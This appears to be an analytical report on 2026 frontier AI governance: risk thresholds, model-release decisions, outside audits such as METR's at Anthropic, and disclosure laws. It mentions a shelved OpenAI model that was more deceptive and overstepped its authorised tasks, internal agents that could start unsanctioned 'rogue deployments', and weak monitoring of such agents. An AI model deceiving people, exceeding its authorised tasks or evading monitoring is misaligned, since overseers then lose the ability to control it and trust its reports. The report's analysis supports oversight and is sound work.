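Better numbers can still leave a very wide range of risk estimates. For novel biological weapons, the August report estimates a 1–10% chance that any given threat actor makes a serious attempt, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that someone then uses the weapon. The resulting estimates run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches multiplying the three probabilities together and assuming ten such actors. If the loss were $10 trillion and a safeguard prevented 1% of it, the safeguard would save an average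 of $500,000 a year at the bottom of the range and $200 million a year at the top. Mowshowitz considers several of these inputs too low, so the risk may exceed even the top of the range.

The rule also depends on whose losses a company counts. If only $1 billion of the $10 billion would fall on the developer, through lawsuits and lost business, its own trigger rises from 1% to 10%. Executives who consider only the company's finances will therefore reject some safeguards that would benefit society. Many people would object to weighing millions of possible deaths against a company's costs at all, and a board may reasonably set a limit on risk that no commercial benefit can override.

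### A decision against release

Companies usually respond to a worrying capability by releasing the model with more safeguards. In September 2026 OpenAI instead shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The Wall Street Journal had reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

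Evidence that the model deceived people was easier to act on than a failure to rule out a dangerous capability. Models may behave better than usual in tests, so deception even there is a clear warning to the developer. Extra filters on what users can ask would also do little to stop a model from exceeding its instructions on its own.

The decision shows that a large developer can turn down a release at some commercial cost, though the cost was limited because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from the same month, says that the company's stricter requirements are slowing releases.

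### When thresholds change as models approach them

A company can also avoid a costly decision by changing the threshold. Anthropic's log of policy changes lists four revisions that narrowed a threshold or made a standard easier to meet.

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Ability to survive and copy itself now leads to more testing, and no longer triggers stronger safeguards automatically | Models at that level do not need the stronger safeguards |
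| May 2025 | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders | Theft by a few employees adds little to the risks in question |
| May 2026 | Novel-weapons threshold covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, where it used to cover AI that can "significantly help" | The new wording better matches the threat |
| July 2026 | Automated-research threshold excludes AI that only offsets a slowdown | The aim is to detect runaway self-improvement |

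The timing of these changes invites suspicion. The May 2025 change took effect eight days before Anthropic released Opus 4, the first model it protected under that standard. After the May 2026 change, the August report found that Anthropic's models might give relevant threat actors significant uplift but did not meet the new threshold. This finding nearly implies that the models might have met the old threshold.

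Mowshowitz argues that companies should honour a threshold even when they think a particular crossing should not count, because advance commitments are meant to stop people who are rushing towards a release from talking themselves out of those commitments. He accepts that companies must sometimes relax a rule, since otherwise nobody would dare to write a strict one, but he wants a much higher bar for changes made while a model is awaiting release.

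Holden Karnofsky, in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), takes significant responsibility for Anthropic's rewrite and defends it. He says some of the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work. He would like some friction in the revision process, but wants people to judge each revision on its merits without presuming that a looser rule is worse. His argument has some merit. Anthropic wrote its first thresholds in 2023 with little idea of how dangerous abilities would develop, and money spent meeting a badly chosen threshold is not available for better protections. Some revisions also made the policy stricter, such as the 2024 revision that added a threshold for AI research.

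Even when there are good reasons for a policy change, a conflict of interest remains, because the two executives who decide whether a model may go ahead also propose the policy changes that the board approves. A company could remove most of the temptation to loosen a threshold so that a model passes, while still being able to correct mistakes, by applying the looser threshold only to models it has not yet begun to test. Where that is impractical, it could publish its verdict under both the old and new wording.

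OpenAI was in a similar position with Astra. It was already rewriting its framework in August, but in September it applied the existing Critical threshold and accepted that the model had crossed it.

### What the law asks of directors

Anthropic and OpenAI are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts have developed a duty of oversight since the *Caremark* decision of 1996. Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that alerts them to important risks, and must not knowingly ignore its warnings. Shareholders can sue on the company's behalf if directors fail to meet either requirement.

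In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court applied the duty to the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. Shareholders alleged that managers had received repeated warnings about contamination, but that the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no process for learning of such warnings. The court let the case proceed, reasoning that food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. In 2021 a lower court let a similar claim proceed against Boeing's directors after two crashes of its 737 MAX aircraft.

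A court could well see catastrophic misuse or loss of control as equally central to a frontier developer. Its directors would then need regular reports on those risks and a way to hear bad news that executives might prefer to withhold. Anthropic's practice of sending internal criticism to the board along with the risk report should help, as should OpenAI's safety committee.

Shareholders who claim that directors failed in their duty of oversight must show bad faith, which is much harder to prove than poor judgement. The duty does not require directors to make the right decision, choose the best available tests, commission an outside audit or stop a release because experts disagree. In 2009 a Delaware court dismissed oversight claims against Citigroup's directors over losses on subprime mortgages, because failing to foresee the extent of a business risk was not enough to show bad faith. Courts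 apply the duty more readily when a company breaks the law. California's SB 53 therefore gives boards a stronger reason to check whether the company is following its own safety framework.

Both companies are also public benefit corporations, so their directors must balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. The law leaves that balance largely to the directors, and only shareholders with a substantial holding can sue over it. A board that carefully discussed the August report and then wrongly decided to carry on would probably face little legal risk. The risk would be greater if the board had never put the report on its agenda.

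## What outside audits can and cannot establish

Directors, regulators and investors learn most of what they know about a model's risks from the company that built it. An external assessor, an organisation outside the developer that examines its models, evidence or practices, can give them a second opinion. People call nearly any such examination an audit, whether the assessor checks whether a company follows its own rules, reviews its argument that a risk is low, or gathers new evidence. A good result means something different in each case.

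### Compliance, argument and evidence

A compliance audit compares what a company does with what its safety framework promises. For Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research, an auditor would check that staff assessed every model the policy covers, that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approved the assessment, and that the board then received it. Auditors can answer most of these questions from company records, and two competent auditors should reach the same answer. But an auditor could truthfully report full compliance with a poor framework that promises very little. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks in 2025, the median score was 18%.

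In an argument review, the reviewer checks whether the evidence in the company's written case supports its conclusion and whether the company is more confident than it should be. METR did this in May, when it agreed with Anthropic that the risk from automated research was very low but did not accept a staff survey as adequate support. A reviewer who has only the company's document can find bad reasoning but will usually miss a relevant fact the company left out.

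In an investigation, assessors gather their own evidence by testing models, interviewing staff or analysing internal data. They may learn something that the company had not worked out. Investigations take the most time and depend most heavily on what the company agrees to show.

Suppose a company writes that AI has not yet doubled the speed of its research. A compliance auditor could confirm that the right people had approved the statement, and a reviewer could find the reasoning sound. An investigator who measured the speedup might still get a figure too close to two to determine whether the statement was true. METR's work at Anthropic in 2026 had roughly this result.

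### Four levels of assurance

An audit's conclusion is only as reliable as the information the auditor had to take on trust. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) that would show readers how much the auditor took on trust.

| Level | Access and method | What the auditor can support | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A time-limited audit that relies heavily on information from the company | Conclusions mainly about a particular system | The best of existing practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
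| AAL-2 | More non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements | Conclusions about risk across the company | The proposed near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Deeper access, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | Greater confidence across the company's systems and procedures | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous checking that can withstand deception | Conclusions that rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

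A company might claim that it monitors everything its internal AI agents do. In the least demanding audit, the auditor would read the company's description of the monitoring and perhaps test the monitoring on one model. With more access, the auditor could pick days at random, inspect the logs and interview the engineers on duty. In the most demanding audit, the auditor would also have to detect whether anyone had altered the logs, and nobody yet has a dependable way of doing that inside a frontier developer.

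The levels cover the whole company because a model that is never released can still cause harm if it is stolen or used internally. Brundage and colleagues would therefore give auditors access to governance records and figures on computing power as well as to models, with more access for higher levels of assurance. They also want each finding to list the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when any of them fails. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, so they have an interest in more auditing, but they still rated half of the levels as out of reach.

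### The terms METR worked under

METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses. It runs on donations, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), though companies supply access and free tokens to run their models. The terms of publication varied a good deal during 2026.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* presents a pilot assessment of AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In September, METR (2026) summarised a short evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published on 20 October, examines part of Anthropic's August report. On 5 November, METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's work, along with a review of the August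 report's section on that subject.

| METR's work | What the company could do before publication |
|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies, spring | Redact its own non-public information, or leave the pilot silently, but not veto the report |
| Mythos 5.1 summary, September | Review and edit the text, which METR then signed off |
| Misalignment review, 20 October | Veto the review or redact any part of it |
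| Acceleration assessment and review, 5 November | Redact non-public information, while METR could disclose that it had done so and whether findings depended on it |

Before the pilot, some agreements required METR to submit evaluation reports for approval. The pilot removed that requirement, but Anthropic had more control over the October review than over the spring report. Jurkovic and colleagues explain that they had started under older terms and expected later projects to have different ones.

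Letting companies veto reviews can mislead readers even when every published sentence is true. Suppose assessors write ten reviews, six favourable and four critical, and companies block half of the critical ones. Readers then see six favourable reviews out of eight, and think better of the companies than the assessors do. The pilot let companies withdraw without disclosure, which had a similar effect. Four companies appear in the report, and readers cannot tell whether a fifth took part and withdrew.

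METR was unusually frank about how its need for good relations with the companies had influenced the pilot. It offered the silent exit partly for that reason, and set a fairly high bar for objecting to a redaction. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main finding, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. It stood by its conclusion that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission) but could not have made them hard to shut down. Even if that conclusion is right, an assessor less dependent on the companies might have written a harsher report.

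### The October review

For the October review, which METR called relatively lightweight, it worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the August risk report and did no interviews or tests. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low. They based this mainly on the limits of what the models could do, and gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

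How long an audit's safety verdict lasts depends on the reason for it. A model that is safe because its safeguards work may remain safe as it improves, but a verdict based on the model not being capable enough to do much damage becomes less reassuring with each new model.

The internal report also included examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted this criticism but did neither. METR made minor changes after the company commented, but kept all its conclusions. This is decent evidence that Anthropic did not abuse its veto in this case, though readers have this evidence only because the review came out.

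According to Bot Mutiny, METR and Redwood Research also reported weaknesses that month in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal AI agents. OpenAI told them it had fixed the weaknesses affecting live systems, but METR had not verified this.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR conducted a full investigation of research speed at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working inside the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They also saw the scores of unreleased models and the dates when most employees got access to them. Someone who saw only public launches would not know those dates, and could think the company's best model was months less advanced than it was.

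Brinsa reports that METR got more access than it expected, though Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models and was not given the chance, so its conclusions rest on Anthropic's records and on what staff told it. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and improving its models, before METR had reached any conclusion about that split. On the scale in *Frontier AI Auditing*, the work probably falls between the first and second levels. It went well beyond testing a single model, but METR could not have ruled out a determined attempt to deceive it.

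Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025, though a figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, but researchers described "signs of life".

The interviews helped explain the numbers, and an investigator with only the benchmark scores could not have said much about the cause. One researcher said that needing a day or two of coding per idea had once put people off some experiments, but with AI they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence,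 and an investigator who relied on them alone would have badly exaggerated the effect.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic could redact any non-public information. It let METR state its main conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR listed what it had seen but could not describe, including key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR wrote that the public had to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal.

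Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. He conceded that the missing details would make the work harder for outsiders to verify, but said they had commercial value and might help competitors speed up. The risk of speeding up competitors is a better reason to withhold details than embarrassment, because anyone worried about the pace of AI development should also worry about spreading methods that increase it. That reason is stronger for withholding an account of how Anthropic improved its training than for withholding a single number for how much faster its research had become.

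Because METR had the right to disclose the redactions, readers can see where its argument depends on hidden evidence, but they can't judge whether that evidence was strong. METR said that much of it had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took METR to be implying that the private case was stronger than the public one. He especially regretted the loss of the analysis of bottlenecks, which bears on whether research will keep accelerating.

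There are some reasons to trust METR's judgement here. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the evidence seems to have changed their minds. METR also disclosed that one team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work. But readers would have much better grounds for confidence if they could check the calculation themselves.

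One dispute shows how far an outsider can get with the published part. METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts the share below half, on the grounds that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to buy them more computing power for experiments. He uses a model in which

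software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Suppose AI doubles the effective amount of labour and the company doubles its research compute to match. Progress then doubles, but the extra labour alone would have raised it by only 46%, because 2^0.55 is about 1.46. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is separate from the compute researchers use for experiments. Settling the matter would require detailed figures on how Anthropic's research compute had grown. Without them, Tadepalli had to argue from a model and from what a sensible company would do. An assessor inside the company could ask for the figures.

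### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR also read the private version of the August risk report, so it could compare Anthropic's public statements with its internal ones. In the public version, which Brinsa quotes, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

According to Brinsa, the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two, and Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But the company added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR had calculated 1.97 from the report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

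The public sentence accurately reported Anthropic's central estimate, and the company has some defence because it believed that estimate was too high. But the sentence omitted the uncertainty. Readers could have taken it to mean 1.2 or 1.5 as easily as 1.97, and could not have known that Anthropic considered a figure above two plausible. This uncertainty mattered most because a doubling was part of Anthropic's threshold. An argument review based on the public text would not have found the discrepancy.

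METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because the threshold is meant to give notice before the danger becomes acute.

Ajeya Cotra went further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), concluding from the public text that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but neither took part in the assessment nor saw the unredacted report. Anthropic had just told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The disagreement is partly about the facts and partly about the baseline. METR thought an unusually slow earlier period might have inflated its own ratio.

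The review came out 113 days after the date it concerned. At the latest reported rate, the length of tasks that leading models can finish doubles in about that time. An investigation can therefore correct the record about July quite convincingly and still not help a board decide in November whether to go ahead with its next model.

### New demand for auditors

Until recently, companies chose whether to let assessors in. Illinois has passed the first US state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The governor signed it in July 2026, and the audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). If auditors check only whether a company follows its published framework, their reports will share any flaws in the framework. Such audits would still be useful, because a company that expects an auditor to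 read its records is more likely to keep them and to act as they describe.

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, works on a much shorter schedule. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so auditors may be under contract for at least a month before they have an agreed standard to audit against.

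Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes a pledge to work with "independent external auditors or evaluators". That wording could cover anything from a paperwork check to months inside the company. Anthropic chose an ambitious arrangement, and in October it began giving a METR team access much like an employee's. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team has six members, company hardware and a place to work, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consultancy Accenture. Another signatory could choose a far narrower arrangement and still accurately say that it had hired an outside auditor.

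### When polluters stopped choosing their auditors

Anthropic says evaluators should be independent and hold no equity in the company they evaluate, but it still chose which evaluators to invite. The best evidence on whether such a choice matters comes from a randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*).

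The trial covered 473 plants over two years. About half, the control group, kept the ordinary system, in which each plant chose its auditor and paid the fee. For the rest, the researchers and the state regulator changed several things together:

- They assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- They paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central fund.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditor's measurements.
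- In the second year, they tied part of the auditor's pay to accuracy.

Under the ordinary system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Auditors who worked under both systems were more honest under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from employing better people. In response, plants cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters.

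Take 100 plants, of which 59 break the particulate limit and 41 comply. If auditors report seven violators, all of them correctly, they pass the other 93. The chance that a plant with a pass really complies is then

41 / 93 = 44%

Without any audit the chance was 41%, so a pass was worth almost nothing. If the number of false passes falls by 80%, from 52 to about 10, the chance becomes

41 / 51 = 80%

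The second figure is only an illustration, because the 80% reduction is an average across several pollutants. It still shows how an audit can go from nearly worthless to quite informative without a better instrument.

The researchers changed several incentives together, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. METR takes no fee, so it already avoids one of the problems in Gujarat. But Anthropic decides whether to invite it back and what to show it, and METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. Losing access could be as serious for an assessor that depends on it as losing a client.

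Most of the Gujarat reforms would carry over to AI audits. A public body could assign assessors to developers and pay them from a levy on the industry. Brundage and colleagues propose milder measures, such as disclosure of financial ties and standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor. They also want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of US public companies.

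Repeat measurements would be harder to copy in frontier AI audits. An engineer who returns to a chimney should get about the same reading as an honest auditor, so a large difference is a sign of cheating or carelessness. METR's own alternative analyses of one set of benchmark scores gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9. Two honest teams could therefore differ as much as an honest team and a compliant one. The trial shows that better incentives make auditors report what they measure, but its auditors had instruments that worked, which auditors of frontier AI often lack.

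### Skills, access and computing power

Critics of mandatory audits point out that few people outside the companies have the skills to do them. A rough estimate suggests that the number needed is not enormous. METR's assessment took about 27 person-weeks (2.5 people for 11 weeks) and covered one subject at one company. Four such assessments a year at each of the six companies that signed up to the Accord's deadline would take

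6 × 4 × 27.5 = 660 person-weeks

or about 14 people working full time for 46 weeks a year. To repeat each assessment every quarter, so that it kept up with new models, would take about 57.

Finding 57 people is possible, but they would need to understand frontier research well enough to notice what a company had left out. The companies want to hire the same people, as the job offer to METR's team member shows. Brundage and colleagues suggest accreditation, subcontracting between specialist firms, and cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers. Cooling-off periods would protect independence but worsen the shortage, since recent employees know the most about how the companies work.

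Companies object to deep access because a leak could help competitors or attackers. Other industries deal with this by letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on site under strict confidentiality agreements. A company could also publish a redacted report and give the full one to its board and, in some cases, a regulator. McCandlish's argument about competitors is a reason to keep METR's evidence from the public, but not obviously from a government. Mowshowitz endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and urged legislators to read the full report.

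Assessors also need a company's staff to feel free to talk to them. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October. One of them said he was told that the problem was how he communicated with METR. The company says the dispute was not about safety concerns.

A shortage of computing power limits some audits more than others. For the September evaluation of Mythos 5.1, METR had access to the model for ten business days and ran a small number of its own tests. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. An assessor with such limited resources may well fail to bring out a model's full ability, and so cannot rule much out. During the eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR used its free tokens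 mostly to analyse data. A shortage of computing power is therefore a strong objection to relying on outsiders to test abilities, but a weak one to letting them examine records. For ability tests, a contract could entitle the assessor to computing power equal to a fixed share of what the company used for its own tests.

### Auditing without agreed standards

An accountant auditing a company's books can check them against detailed rules, but nobody has written comparable rules for judging whether the risk of losing control of an AI model is acceptable. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that developers' claims are too general for an auditor to cleanly confirm or refute. If an auditor approved a risk rating of "low", for example, each reader could take the auditor to have endorsed a different probability.

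Advocates of auditing reply that standards in other fields developed through practice, and that waiting for standards here would leave companies to assess themselves. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that audits could become a box-ticking exercise, and want auditors to choose their own measures instead of validating those the company prefers. Both sides have a point, depending on the kind of audit. An auditor can already check whether a company kept its promises, because the promises supply the standard, but it is too early to certify that a model is safe.

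Cotra would prioritize investigations that publish as much of their evidence as possible. Developers could then copy safety methods that worked elsewhere, scientists with no stake in a company could help debate standards, and readers could tell careful assessors from lenient ones. She thinks METR came fairly close to this in its August investigation of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. She told readers that they could interpret that report about as well as she could. Readers were much less able to judge METR's November assessment of Anthropic, because the company had removed most of the evidence they would have needed.

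## What companies must disclose, and what stays hidden

When benchmarks are unreliable, a developer's case for safety rests mainly on its reasoning, which outsiders can check only if the company publishes it. Publication also lets them compare what the company says now with what it said last year and notice broken promises, neither of which requires a reliable benchmark.

How reassuring a disclosure looks depends largely on its level of detail. Anthropic's staff survey on Claude Opus 4.6 looked most reassuring in the Risk Report, which gave the final count, less so in the system card, which gave the original answers, and less still in light of METR's criticism of the answer options.

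For readers to judge a rule-out that depends on opinion, a company would have to publish:

- the exact questions and answer options, and how much the respondents had used the model
- every answer, before and after any follow-up
- the result that would have changed the decision, fixed in advance
- the strongest objections from its own staff, without their names
- a range for each important estimate
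- what it withheld, why, and whether the conclusion depends on it

For example, if Anthropic's August report had given a range, readers would have learned that AI might already have doubled the pace of the company's research. No law yet requires companies to disclose this much.

### Publication duties in California, New York and the EU

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework and review it every year. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days. With each new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card can serve as this report.

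New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its section on publication, *Transparency requirements* (New York State Senate, 2026), repeats most of the Californian text, but it requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" thresholds and safeguards, whereas California's law requires a description of how the company "approaches" them.

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories give the EU's AI Office their full framework and a full report on each model that could pose large-scale risks. They publish summaries only where necessary to assess or reduce those risks.

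| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework | Public | Public, "in detail" | Full text to the AI Office, public summary where necessary |
| Report on a model | Public, at or before release | Public, at or before release | Full text to the AI Office, normally by release, with a public summary where necessary |
| Internal use | Confidential summary to the state's Office of Emergency Services, by default every three months | Confidential summary to a state office, by default every three months | No separate periodic report, since the duties centre on models for the EU market |
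| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, security, public safety, legal duties | The same | Sensitive details, from the public summaries |

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that governments are converging on the outlines of frontier AI rules but still disagree about definitions and scope. The definition of "deploy" in SB 53, for example, affects which models need a transparency report. A company deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, so a model that only employees use needs no report. SB 53 therefore did not require Anthropic to publish one for Model 2, the internal model it disclosed in August. Claude Mythos Preview did count as deployed, because selected partners could use it.

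The Carnegie Endowment (2025) explains that a company's framework must cover extensive use of its models by its own staff, including the risk that a model gets around internal oversight. But the public sees only the general procedure. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, late amendments to the bill made the assessments of particular internal models confidential.

Even the state receives only a summary of those assessments, and the company may choose another reasonable schedule instead of quarterly. In New York, the office, which is part of the Department of Financial Services (IRMI, *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*), has to agree to the schedule. *Reporting* (New York State Senate, 2026) allows the office to pass the summaries to other government bodies. California's law provides for passing on incident reports and employees'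 reports but does not mention these summaries.

Both states make a company describe and justify its redactions, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and keep the unredacted version for five years. Neither state's publication rule gives an agency the right to read that version on request. An early version of the New York bill, the New York State Assembly's *A. 6453*, would have given the attorney general that access and required companies to keep test records detailed enough for someone else to repeat the tests. Such records would have been especially useful for weak measurements, because repeating a test can show how much its result depends on the set-up.

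### How companies have complied

The duty to publish a framework was easy to meet. METR counted twelve developers that already had one in December 2025, the month before SB 53 took effect. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University said in Bloomberg Law's *AI Companies Wrestle With Compliance of California Safety Law* (2025) that the companies covered were "basically already doing these things". The companies were less sure how to comply while protecting their trade secrets.

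Some companies now keep their compliance document separate from their voluntary safety policy. Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy, according to the news site TensorFeed. OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026. SB 53 penalises a company for failing to follow "its own frontier AI framework". If that phrase covers only the compliance document, a company could loosen its voluntary policy without publishing the justification that the law requires. Anthropic's promise to delay certain models is in the voluntary policy, so California may be unable to enforce it. The law's ban on materially false statements about managing catastrophic risk could still apply if the company misdescribed what it was doing.

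Voluntary disclosure had been shrinking before the law took effect, and a legal duty can at least stop a company from dropping out. The share of companies that submitted reports for Stanford's transparency index fell from 74% to 30%, according to the blog ControlPlane Labs, and Stanford's researchers had to compile Anthropic's report themselves.

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment published *Trust but Verify*, a review of how to implement SB 53, with Scott Singer as lead writer. It describes a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies check what they say (Ziosi, 2026). It is easy to see what companies publish, but the review says California still has to improve its ability to evaluate it and make sure that the state learns enough about serious incidents. Contributors to the review have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI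 and the California office that receives the companies' reports, so the state, like METR, competes with the companies for expertise.

*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025) objects that the law holds companies to their commitments but lacks verification. A published framework and an on-time transparency report show that a company has met its duty to publish, but they are much weaker evidence that it tested its models as it said it would.

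### The dispute over secrecy

Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing power and training. Its solution is to give outside evaluators deep access and have them publish evidence and reasoned conclusions, which works only if they can publish enough.

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported on 13 October that both companies had sought significant control over publication. Its two sources said the companies feared that evaluators working on their premises would take secrets to rivals. The parties were discussing whether company staff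 should watch the evaluators work and whether to bar evaluators from working at two companies at once.

According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over evaluators' reports until at least 5 October, although by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic replied that evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. With new evaluators, it reserves the right to check and approve reports until they understand its models better. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports and said it normally removes confidential details and lets evaluators disclose any large cuts.

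The fear of leaks is reasonable, since an evaluator who moves between rivals would probably remember what they saw at the first. But the proposed precautions would weaken the evaluations. Employees may say less to an evaluator when a colleague is in the room, and banning evaluators from working at two companies would make the companies harder to compare. A person familiar with past dealings told Reuters that the information companies most want to protect can overlap with what evaluators need to judge risk. For example, Anthropic's spending on research computing would interest both a competitor and anyone trying to work out how much of Anthropic's acceleration is due to AI.

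Critics think the companies withhold too much. Brinsa complained that with METR's November report the public "got the verdict without the evidence". In September a letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had set conditions for placing evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026). Governments also withhold information. Gold (2026) reported in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* that, also in September, more than two dozen organisations from the American left and right asked the White House to publish its own voluntary AI security framework.

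On 27 November, Liam Byrne, chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the full METR report. White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December, writing that the withheld material was highly commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

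### Between publication and secrecy

Byrne (2026) replied the same day. He accepted the case for not publishing commercial secrets, but argued that this was no reason to withhold them from a committee that would read them in confidence. He asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. This narrows the dispute, because a confidential copy would help competitors only if the committee leaked it. If Anthropic refuses again, it will have to argue that the committee can't keep the information confidential or doesn't need it.

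The EU code applies the same idea routinely, with full reports for the regulator and summaries for everyone else. Officials can then compare the two and object if the summary sounds more confident than the full report, as METR did with Anthropic's August report. This depends on officials having the time to read the full reports and the expertise to follow the technical arguments. The public also has to trust these officials, because it can't tell whether a regulator that reports no problems has missed one.

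A company could also publish a redacted report now and restore most of the text later, since a training method that would help a competitor today may be common knowledge in a year. Late publication can't inform the original decision, but a company has a reason to make its argument carefully if it expects readers to see all of it eventually. To prove that it hadn't rewritten the report in the meantime, the company could publish a cryptographic hash of the full text with the redacted version. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code.

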